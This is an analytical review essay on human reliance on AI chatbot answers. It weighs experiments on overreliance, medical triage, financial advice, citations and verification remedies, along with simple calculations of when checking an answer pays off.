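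Warmth didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people checked. Accuracy may have changed less than agreement because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

Trust worked in a similar way. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when this one was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Yazan and colleagues also found underreliance. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its right answers as well as its wrong ones, and on balance this made them slightly less accurate. The sample is a little unusual, because participants had to install a browser extension that recorded the sites they visited, and most people who saw that requirement dropped out. (A later section covers what leads people to check.)

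### Is it rational to defer?

It is sensible to follow a system that is usually right, even though this will sometimes mean accepting a wrong answer. Accepting one is therefore not always a failure of judgment, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Their own figures show how strong the objection is. Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, and that its benefits and harms scale in proportion. A correct answer adds 25 points and a faulty one takes away 15, so people break even when

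25 × a = 15 × (1 − a),

which gives a = 15/40, or 37.5%. (The unrounded figures give 36%.) Above that level, access to the AI makes people more accurate on average. The AI in the first experiment was right half the time, and people who had it did in fact score higher overall than people who didn't, at about 51% compared with 46%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 67%.

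The break-even point depends on how well people do alone. For the participants in the third experiment who got payment and feedback, the same calculation gives about 53%, a rough figure because each participant did only one puzzle without AI. The effects also may not scale in proportion, because people would probably follow a more reliable AI more often, so each of its rare errors would mislead more of them. If they copied every answer, their accuracy would equal the AI's, and the break-even point in the first experiment would be 45.8%. Current models' accuracy on puzzles of this kind is well above all of these thresholds.

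Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for their results. It is still a possible explanation, because what is sensible depends on what people know at the time. Their participants knew only that an AI had answered a factual question, and nobody told them the question had been picked to trip it up. A confidence of 76 was far too high for Step 3.5 Flash, but it might have been about right for one of the newer models.

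*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People overrely on the AI if they follow it more often than that decision-maker would, so accepting one wrong answer isn't enough to show overreliance. The framework also distinguishes the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 93% of the right answers but also 80% of the wrong ones, so they seem to have been weak at telling when to follow the AI.

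The results on incentives are the best evidence that deference wasn't fully rational. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who were offered a few cents did better with the same advice, even though they got no feedback. The money would not have helped if they had no way of spotting bad advice, so they had some relevant knowledge or doubts that they weren't using. It is reasonable not to think hard about a turtle's color in a children's film when nothing depends on the answer, but the same habit is harder to defend when the question is medical.

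### Rare errors and shared errors

A break-even point based on average accuracy treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose people alone get 10 out of 100 questions about drug doses wrong, and an AI gets 2 wrong. Following the AI is better unless its errors are, on average, more than five times as harmful. They could be, because people who are unsure about a dose often ask a pharmacist, and a confident wrong answer can stop them from asking. The loss of "I don't know" therefore matters more than the film questions suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up. They also argue that better AI makes the remaining errors harder to notice, since its output is more convincing. If so, the harm falls more slowly than the error rate.

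Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes. Take 101 people who each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and whose errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises to 90%, but the majority's falls to 90%, and when it is wrong, nobody disagrees. Real people's errors are never fully independent, so the example exaggerates the loss, but it shows how an AI can improve every individual's accuracy and still make a group worse at catching errors. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar concern that when hospitals and public agencies buy the same system, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

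### Belief offloading, and trusting an expert

The experiments above recorded answers that people gave within minutes of seeing the AI's. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) consider what happens afterwards. They propose three conditions for "belief offloading": the person adopts a belief because of the AI's output, then reasons or acts on it, and still holds it in later situations. The man with the cough would meet all three if he stopped his tablets on a chatbot's advice and, a year later, still told doctors that he couldn't take that kind of drug.

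Guingrich and colleagues distinguish offloading from delegation, in which someone asks the AI to collect the arguments but makes up their own mind. In their example of offloading, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and is still shopping there months later, though a cheaper shop would have suited their values better. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

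It isn't obvious that belief offloading differs from trusting an expert. Guingrich and colleagues say that human testimony passes on a belief that someone already holds, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced alone. This distinction is weak because most patients could not have produced their doctor's diagnosis either. Patients also act on the diagnosis and keep believing it, so a visit to the doctor would meet all three conditions for belief offloading. People would know very little if they refused to form beliefs by trusting experts.

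The practical differences between doctors and chatbots are more convincing. A doctor has a license, works within a field and can be held responsible for bad advice. A chatbot answers questions about medicine, tax law and films in the same fluent tone, so good answers on one subject are weak evidence that it will be right about another. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests a sensible test, which is whether people defer to a system beyond the abilities it has demonstrated. The same test applies to trust in people, such as when a patient takes investment advice from a doctor.

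Second opinions are also less independent when they come from the same chatbot. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can see another doctor, who may have trained elsewhere and is likely to make somewhat different mistakes, but two friends who ask the same chatbot may get the same error and take it as confirmation. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users rely on a few models, so an update to one could shift very many people's beliefs in the same direction.

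## Do people decide better with AI answers than without them?

In the puzzle experiments, the AI had an answer ready and the user only had to copy it. Most decisions ask more of the user. The man with the cough has to mention that he started a new tablet, and if the chatbot lists a cold, acid reflux and the tablet as possible causes, he has to pick the right one. He may also misread the reply, as Wu and colleagues' participants did in about one trial in ten. An accurate system can therefore have inaccurate users. In symbols,

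user's accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × g,

where m is the chance that the right option comes up in the conversation, k is the chance that the user keeps it when it does, and g is the chance that the user gets there anyway when it doesn't. When researchers test a system alone, they usually paste in the complete question. That makes m as high as it can be and leaves k out altogether.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well two models answered 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning with how well people answered them using one of the models. The people were paid 10 cents per right answer. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average. With users, the difference was only 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. Users worded their questions less completely than the researchers did, but they also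 caught some of the models' errors, and the weaker model made more errors to catch. A model's accuracy on a question predicted its users' accuracy poorly, with a correlation of about 0.45, when the researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if the users made no difference.

### Choosing a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose between two SUVs in each of five pairs. The better SUV in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some participants looked up the figures with a search engine, and others used an AI tool that answered each query in prose. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023, gave no links and couldn't refer back to earlier queries.

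The researchers chose the last pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Complexity of queries (up to 5) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Right choice, ordinary pairs | 95% | 92% |
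| Right choice, pair with the planted error | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.1 |

A query's complexity score gave one point for each car, each measurement and the calculation it contained, regardless of its length. On ordinary pairs, the difference in accuracy was well within chance, so the AI tool halved the time taken with no detectable loss of accuracy.

The 47% comes from a question that the researchers picked to make the tool fail, so it doesn't measure everyday accuracy. If one question in ten were like that, AI users would choose correctly about 90% of the time and search users about 92%, and the AI users would still finish in half the time. For most shopping, the time saved is worth the slightly lower accuracy.

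Whether people got a wrong answer depended on how they asked. Of the 51 AI users, 30 sent a single query about the last pair of cars. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, mostly people who had pasted in the whole question, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got correct figures and chose the right car. Nobody who received a wrong answer followed up to check a particular car or measurement, which looks like what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. AI users rated their results as no less reliable than search users did, so they probably didn't notice the mistake.

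GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current tool with web access would probably give the right figure for the 4Runner. The error rate therefore matters much less than the fact that people accepted a wrong figure that looked just like the right ones before it.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried highlighting doubtful figures. They used the even older GPT-3 because it still showed the probability of each token. The tool highlighted a figure in red if its probability was 50% or less. The 120 participants saw either plain text, red highlights only, or red highlights on doubtful figures and green on the others.

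All three groups did well on the ordinary pairs. On the pair with the error, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colors. The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask again. On the last task, 19 people in the plain-text group began with a query comparing both cars in full, and only two of them followed it up usefully. In the groups with highlights, 31 people began the same way and made 15 useful follow-ups.

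This is encouraging, but the setup was generous. The researchers had fed the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. The errors therefore tended to come with low probabilities, and asking again brought up the right figures. An ordinary chatbot can give a wrong figure a high probability, in which case it would turn green, and it may repeat the mistake when someone asks again. Even with highlights, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car. (A later section covers other ways to get people to check.)

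### Medical scenarios

Unlike the car buyers who went wrong, people with symptoms often give the tool an incomplete question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found this in a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website.

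| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | just under half | no significant difference from people using a model |

(The control group's figure for conditions comes from its odds of success, which were 1.76 times those of the people with a model.)

Most news reports led with the fall from 95% to 34%, but the choice of care matters more to a patient. Someone who needs an ambulance and calls one has done the right thing even if they can't name the illness. The chatbots neither improved nor worsened that choice, and the models on their own got it right little more than half the time. The 95% figure also makes the models look somewhat better than they were, because an answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. That favors long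 answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in about a quarter of the cases that the models could solve alone, users had no relevant condition to choose. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

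Participants then dropped many of the right suggestions. The models proposed 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. In the symbols above, m was about 0.69, and k can't have been much above 0.5.

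Judging by those two numbers, helping users keep the right suggestions seems more useful than getting them to tell the models everything. If users had told the models everything but gone on choosing as they did, about 48% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group with a search engine. If they had told the models no more than they did but kept every right suggestion, the figure would have been 69%. These estimates are crude, because a fuller description would probably also get a clearer reply with fewer wrong suggestions.

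### Do newer models change the result?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. OpenAI also noted the models' age, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Better models should be more accurate when given a complete case, but it is less clear that they would fix a problem that arises in the exchange between the model and the user.

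A chatbot can get more facts from people by interviewing them, as a doctor does. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who described their real symptoms. One version of the AI let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while four others asked follow-up questions before listing likely diagnoses. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average, when compared with the diagnoses that 1,228 of the participants reported getting from a clinician. A fixed list of a doctor's standard questions worked about as well as questions the AI made up as it went along.

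That is good evidence, from people who were actually ill, that the problem of missing facts can be fixed. But Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list, counting it as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top five. Someone who reads five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor, which the Oxford participants did badly.

Other tests of newer systems involve no users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of all the emergency cases. When the case description mentioned that friends or family were playing down the symptoms, the tool's advice on borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care. OpenAI objected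 that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to read 52% as the risk to an ordinary user, though real patients do pass on what their families think.

Later models also make these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underrated the urgency of some cases. No one has repeated the Oxford experiment with current models and a control group. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect a smaller gap than in 2024, but not to assume that it has closed.

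### Money and law

Answers to financial questions also depend on what people think to mention. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending, saving and investing. They then gave such prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their lives.

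By the standards of economic theory, most people would do better if they followed the AI's financial advice. Nearly all of the simulated savers had more than $10,000 saved at age 30, while many real respondents at every age had saved little. The advice also favored diversified funds over individual stocks and crypto. It was worse when circumstances changed, because people who lost their jobs were advised to cut spending sharply even if they had enough savings to avoid it. A more detailed prompt, like one an economist might write, reduced this problem, but a typical user asks a simpler question. MIT Sloan gives the example of asking where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

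Prompts written by people with high financial literacy led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than prompts written by people with low literacy. The gaps between people who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance, and between men and women, were similar in size. About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stock-fund holdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from GPT-5.2, which recommended more in stock funds when the researchers added "I am a man" to a prompt than when they labeled the same prompt as a woman's.

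How good the advice looks depends partly on the standard used to judge it. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* found that most of nine language models recommended safer portfolios than 190 professional advisers did for the same fictional clients, but that this did little to reduce long-term volatility. Both studies evaluate the advice, not what people did with it. The simulated savers follow every recommendation for decades, which real savers won't.

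There is even less evidence on law. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work on the legal questions laypeople ask, their willingness to ask a chatbot, and their trust in its replies. None of that work shows whether they then make better legal decisions.

### What people do afterwards

The best evidence on later behavior comes from a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, the figure was 62%.

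The 76% is less alarming given that 60% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed advice. These self-reports therefore partly reflect how readily people say yes to such a question, and perhaps how easy the advice was to follow. People's behavior may change less than they report. In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the AI advisers gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, but had no more effect.

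Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. This is weak evidence against the advice, because even a single 20-minute talk with a good friend might not affect answers to a well-being questionnaire three weeks later. The researchers screened out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the AI's messages.

Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports on a poll by the health research organization KFF, which found that about 42% of Americans who had asked AI about their physical health did not go on to consult a clinician about it. One woman in PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections. Skipping the doctor is a mistake only if the person needed one, and the poll can't show how many did. Participants in the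 Oxford study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, which is some reason for worry, but the control group did too.

Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. In this survey by a British price-comparison site, 23% of AI users said that wrong chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. Some surely lost money or had a health scare. But the survey didn't ask the same question about advice from friends or search engines, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots made anyone's decisions worse on balance.

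People who consult AI about money mostly seem to make the final decision themselves. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) analyzed three months of ChatGPT and Gemini histories from users in the US and India, and found that they overwhelmingly used AI to inform and shape their financial decisions. However, the chat histories don't show what anyone bought or sold.

### When answers help

AI answers help most with tasks like the ordinary car comparisons, where the user can state the whole question in a sentence or two and the reply contains one clear answer. They help less when the user has to know which facts matter, as with symptoms or a household budget. An AI can partly make up for this by asking good questions.

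Skilled users can benefit more from AI answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The most likely reason these results differ so much from the Oxford results is that medical students can tell which findings to report and can recognize a good diagnosis. The trials also used different cases, so the students' training may not explain all of the difference.

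However, trained people can still rely on wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions, asking each 16 questions. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but relied on some of the false answers.

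The harm from a wrong answer depends a good deal on whether the user can see that it is wrong. When a spreadsheet formula produces nonsense, the user usually notices within seconds and asks again. But a car's cargo volume measured with the seats up is a believable number, and so is a drug dose that is twice what it should be.

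## What leads people to check an answer?

Someone who can't tell that a drug dose is wrong has to check it somewhere else. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on such errors, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often treat as the same thing. People may doubt an answer and use it anyway because they are in a hurry, or they may check it against a page that repeats the mistake. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

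A remedy can also make people reject right answers along with wrong ones. Several of the experiments on checking can't detect this problem because they show people only wrong answers.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan and colleagues gave people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and made its answers very easy to check, with a button that opened a Google search for the question. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the answer, which wastes time when it is right, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

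People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. The finding about web searches may not apply to other questions, because the researchers chose questions with confusing search results and gave the chatbot the most common wrong answer from those results. A search could therefore easily turn up the same error.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with more ordinary questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Its 560 participants rated answers that were true, slightly false (gum often blocks the intestines) or absurd (it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter). One group saw only the answers, another saw three Google results beside each answer, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it. Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate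 than the first group did, but only the group that ran searches also rated the true answers as more accurate. A good remedy should do both, but the experiment required the search, so it doesn't show how to get people to search voluntarily.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can express uncertainty about an answer so that people rely on it less or look it up. This helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, hedging made answers less persuasive, which was a drawback on the factual questions because the AI had answered them correctly.

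Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people follow 90% of its unhedged answers but only 60% of its hedged ones.

| When the AI hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 18 |
| On every answer | 48 | 12 |
| On 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones | about 70 | 15 |

Hedging every answer stops people from following 6 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. Selective hedging stops them from following 3 wrong answers and about 2 right ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite research that supports the selective approach. It found that users' confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy when the wording of its explanations matched its internal confidence. Highlighting doubtful figures in color, which helped some of the car buyers, applies the same idea to single words.

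People may not look elsewhere even when an AI's answer is hedged. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested uncertain wording in answers to medical questions. Participants could use other sources, but those with the AI checked them less and gave fewer correct answers than those without it.

### Links raise trust even when nobody follows them

A citation lets readers check a claim quickly. It also makes an answer look well researched, which may persuade them not to bother.

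Aral and colleagues' paper on AI search cites a large experiment from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) as evidence that links raise trust even when they are wrong. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw clickable links with the answers and others did not. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings, with bias reversed, to measure trust. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Including a bad link among them made no detectable difference.

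Li and Aral created bad links by replacing one link in an answer, usually with a dead link and sometimes with a link to an irrelevant page, and left the text unchanged. A dead link doesn't make the claim beside it false, and readers had to click that particular link to notice the problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bad links go unnoticed, but weak evidence that links make people believe false claims. People spent about six seconds longer on pages with links and were most thorough on the first page, but even there a bad link didn't significantly lower their trust.

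In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found a problem or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

Neither experiment measured whether people relied on right and wrong answers. Research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed did, and it found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. These findings are compatible, because links can make most readers slightly more trusting and still keep the few who follow them from relying on wrong answers.

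Aral and colleagues want AI companies to link every substantial claim to the exact passage that supports it. This seems sensible, because users could then check a claim in seconds. However, the passage has to support the claim, and in the 2025 audit they cite, the sources did not fully support nearly half of even the top system's responses.

### Warnings and buttons

Airlines, hospitals and employers increasingly run their own AI advisers, and the easiest safeguard they can add is a general notice that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, warnings about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular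 false claims.

A notice that appears under every answer can't help users tell which answers are wrong, because it appears under right and wrong ones alike. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more useful. In three kinds of task, they helped people spot errors and rely on the system appropriately. An airline could, for example, warn customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong. Little of this research involved real organizations' chatbots, so the effects on actual customers are uncertain.

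A company can be held liable for what its chatbot says, even if it considers the chatbot a separate entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

Telling people to check doesn't seem to work much better than telling them that errors are possible. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once to see which ones affect people's choices. Notices urging verification did not make people more likely to verify. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, while doubts about accuracy made them more likely to.

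Liao and Sundar tested a button for checking answers in *Chat but Verify*. Their 477 participants each asked a question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was chatty for some participants and plainer for others. It came with a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, a button participants had to press, or none of these.

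In one study, people trusted a chatty assistant more, apparently because it made them think less about the limits of machines. An icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the option to verify did so, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report on the study (McVerry, 2026).

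The assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt correct answers. In practice, a company whose button reliably detected errors could use the same check to fix the answer before anyone read it.

### A copilot that won't give the answer

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tried to teach people to check answers for themselves. They built a search "copilot", a chatbot that suggests strategies, such as looking up who runs a website and comparing several sources, but doesn't answer the medical question. Each of 261 people researched one question, for example whether traction helps low back pain (it doesn't). One of three groups had only ordinary search results. The other two also saw an AI Overview that gave the wrong answer when asked the question directly, and one of these also had the copilot.

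| | Opened at least one search result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 85% | 66% |
| Results and wrong overview | 64% | 43% |
| Results, wrong overview and copilot | 42% | 52% |

The copilot was meant to send people to the sources, but fewer people opened any. Most went to the copilot first and spent about three minutes with it, though the study was planned to take seven. They may have run out of patience. Many wanted the copilot to answer the question, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

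The copilot may have undone some of the harm from the wrong overview, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. The copilot group scored 9 points higher than the group with just the overview, which could easily be chance. It scored 14 points lower than the group with ordinary results. Bink and colleagues say that the copilot group did as well as the group with ordinary results because this difference was not statistically significant. That claim is too generous, because the difference missed only the strict threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

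Across all three groups, people who opened a search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. This may be partly because careful people click more, but reading the sources probably helped too. People also favored results that said "yes". When they first clicked a result whose preview said only "yes" or only "no", they picked a "yes" result 97% of the time. "Yes" previews were about twice as common as "no" previews, but that explains only part of the imbalance. The right answer to two of the three questions was "no".

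### Asking for a reason

Making people explain their decisions has had clearer success. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

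Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that chance could explain. So the requirement made students more selective without making them distrust good advice. Payment with feedback had a similar effect in the puzzle experiments.

Extra clicks alone seem to do little to make people check. About 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a third group that could accept the whole list at once. All the students had seen a note saying that AI content can include mistakes.

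The written reasons were often thin, such as "extra evidence always nice". Only 14 of the students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned a factual problem, while 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument or topic. They made the right decision, but might have turned down a genuine theory for the same reason. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted that something was wrong, or simply slowed students down. Tao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and point out that a general rise in suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too. (A later section covers tutoring systems that hold back the answer to help people learn.)

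### What a check costs

Checking takes time, and most answers from a good system don't need it. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of the errors. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *L* the time lost, in minutes, when someone acts on a wrong one. The check saves 0.5 × *e* × *L* minutes per question on average, so it pays off only when

0.5 × *e* × *L* > 1, or *L* > 2 / *e*.

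| Share of answers that are wrong | A check pays off if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 40 minutes |
| 1% | 200 minutes |

If checking also makes people reject right answers, an error has to waste more time before checking is worthwhile. Suppose the error rate is 5%, and people who check reject 2% of the right answers and lose 10 minutes each time. This adds an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.19 minutes, to each check. Checking is then worthwhile only if an error would waste at least about 48 minutes.

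The same reasoning applies to the students. Leaving aside those who accepted everything, the typical student took about three minutes longer when giving reasons, and the requirement led students to accept about one fewer flawed suggestion each. That is worth the time, but half of the suggestions were flawed on purpose. If only one in 20 were flawed, and reasons worked equally well, avoiding each flawed suggestion would take about half an hour of writing reasons.

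It is unreasonable to expect people to check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, so anyone who literally followed the usual advice to check answers would have to check most messages.

Checking selectively makes more sense than checking every answer. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and each check takes a minute and has a 50% chance of catching an error. Checking all 100 catches 2.5 errors on average, or one every 40 minutes. If 3 of the 5 errors are among 20 answers that give a dose, a price or a deadline, checking only those 20 catches 1.5 errors on average, or one about every 13 minutes. This is a good reason to prefer specific warnings to general ones. It also means that people who check less as models improve aren't necessarily being lazy, as long as they still check answers that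 give details such as doses.

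## Are people better informed after asking an AI than after searching the web?

People will leave most AI answers unchecked, so the average accuracy of those answers matters. The usual alternative, web search, also turns up errors, so a fair test compares what people believe after using each. Much of the best evidence comes from studies of politics, where one experiment can measure both knowledge and opinion.

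### The UK trials

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to up to 13% of eligible voters. The question covered current affairs in general, so fewer may have wanted help with their vote. Asked which sources they had used to follow politics, 9% of respondents named chatbots and 54% named television.

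The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 1,147 other people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. For example, one true statement was that keeping someone in prison costs about as much as sending a pupil to Eton, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years. Each person researched two of these topics, picked at random, with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and then rated the statements again.

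Let G be average agreement with the true statements minus average agreement with the false ones. The trial measured

effect of research = (G after − G before) on researched topics − (G after − G before) on the other topics.

Subtracting the change on the other topics removes any effect of answering the same questions twice. Research with either tool helped people tell true statements from false ones, and the two estimated effects were nearly identical. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on their two topics, and search users spent 19.8.

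### Did the trial show that the two are equally good?

A small or noisy study can miss a large difference between two tools, so finding no difference does not show that they are equivalent. An equivalence test can show this. In the Bayesian version, researchers start with a wide range of plausible values for the difference, use the data to work out how probable each value is, and take the interval that holds the most probable 95%. They also decide in advance which differences would be too small to matter, a range called the region of practical equivalence. The tools are equivalent for practical purposes if the whole interval lies inside this region, and they differ if it lies wholly outside. If the interval lies only partly inside, the result is inconclusive.

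Luettgau and colleagues counted any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically equivalent to zero. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in the chatbots' favor, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They took the fact that this interval encloses the equivalence range as support for equivalence, but the usual rule requires the range to enclose the interval. By that rule, the question is still open.

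The effect of doing research was 0.26 on the same scale, so the data are consistent with anything from search being better by about a third of that effect to chatbots being better by half of it. A statistical model with no term for the tool predicted the ratings about as well as one that had it, which is some further evidence that the tool made little difference. The two tools seem about equally good, though with considerable uncertainty. The AI Security Institute, which ran the trials, makes a stronger claim in its summary, saying that knowledge rose "to almost exactly the same extent" with both.

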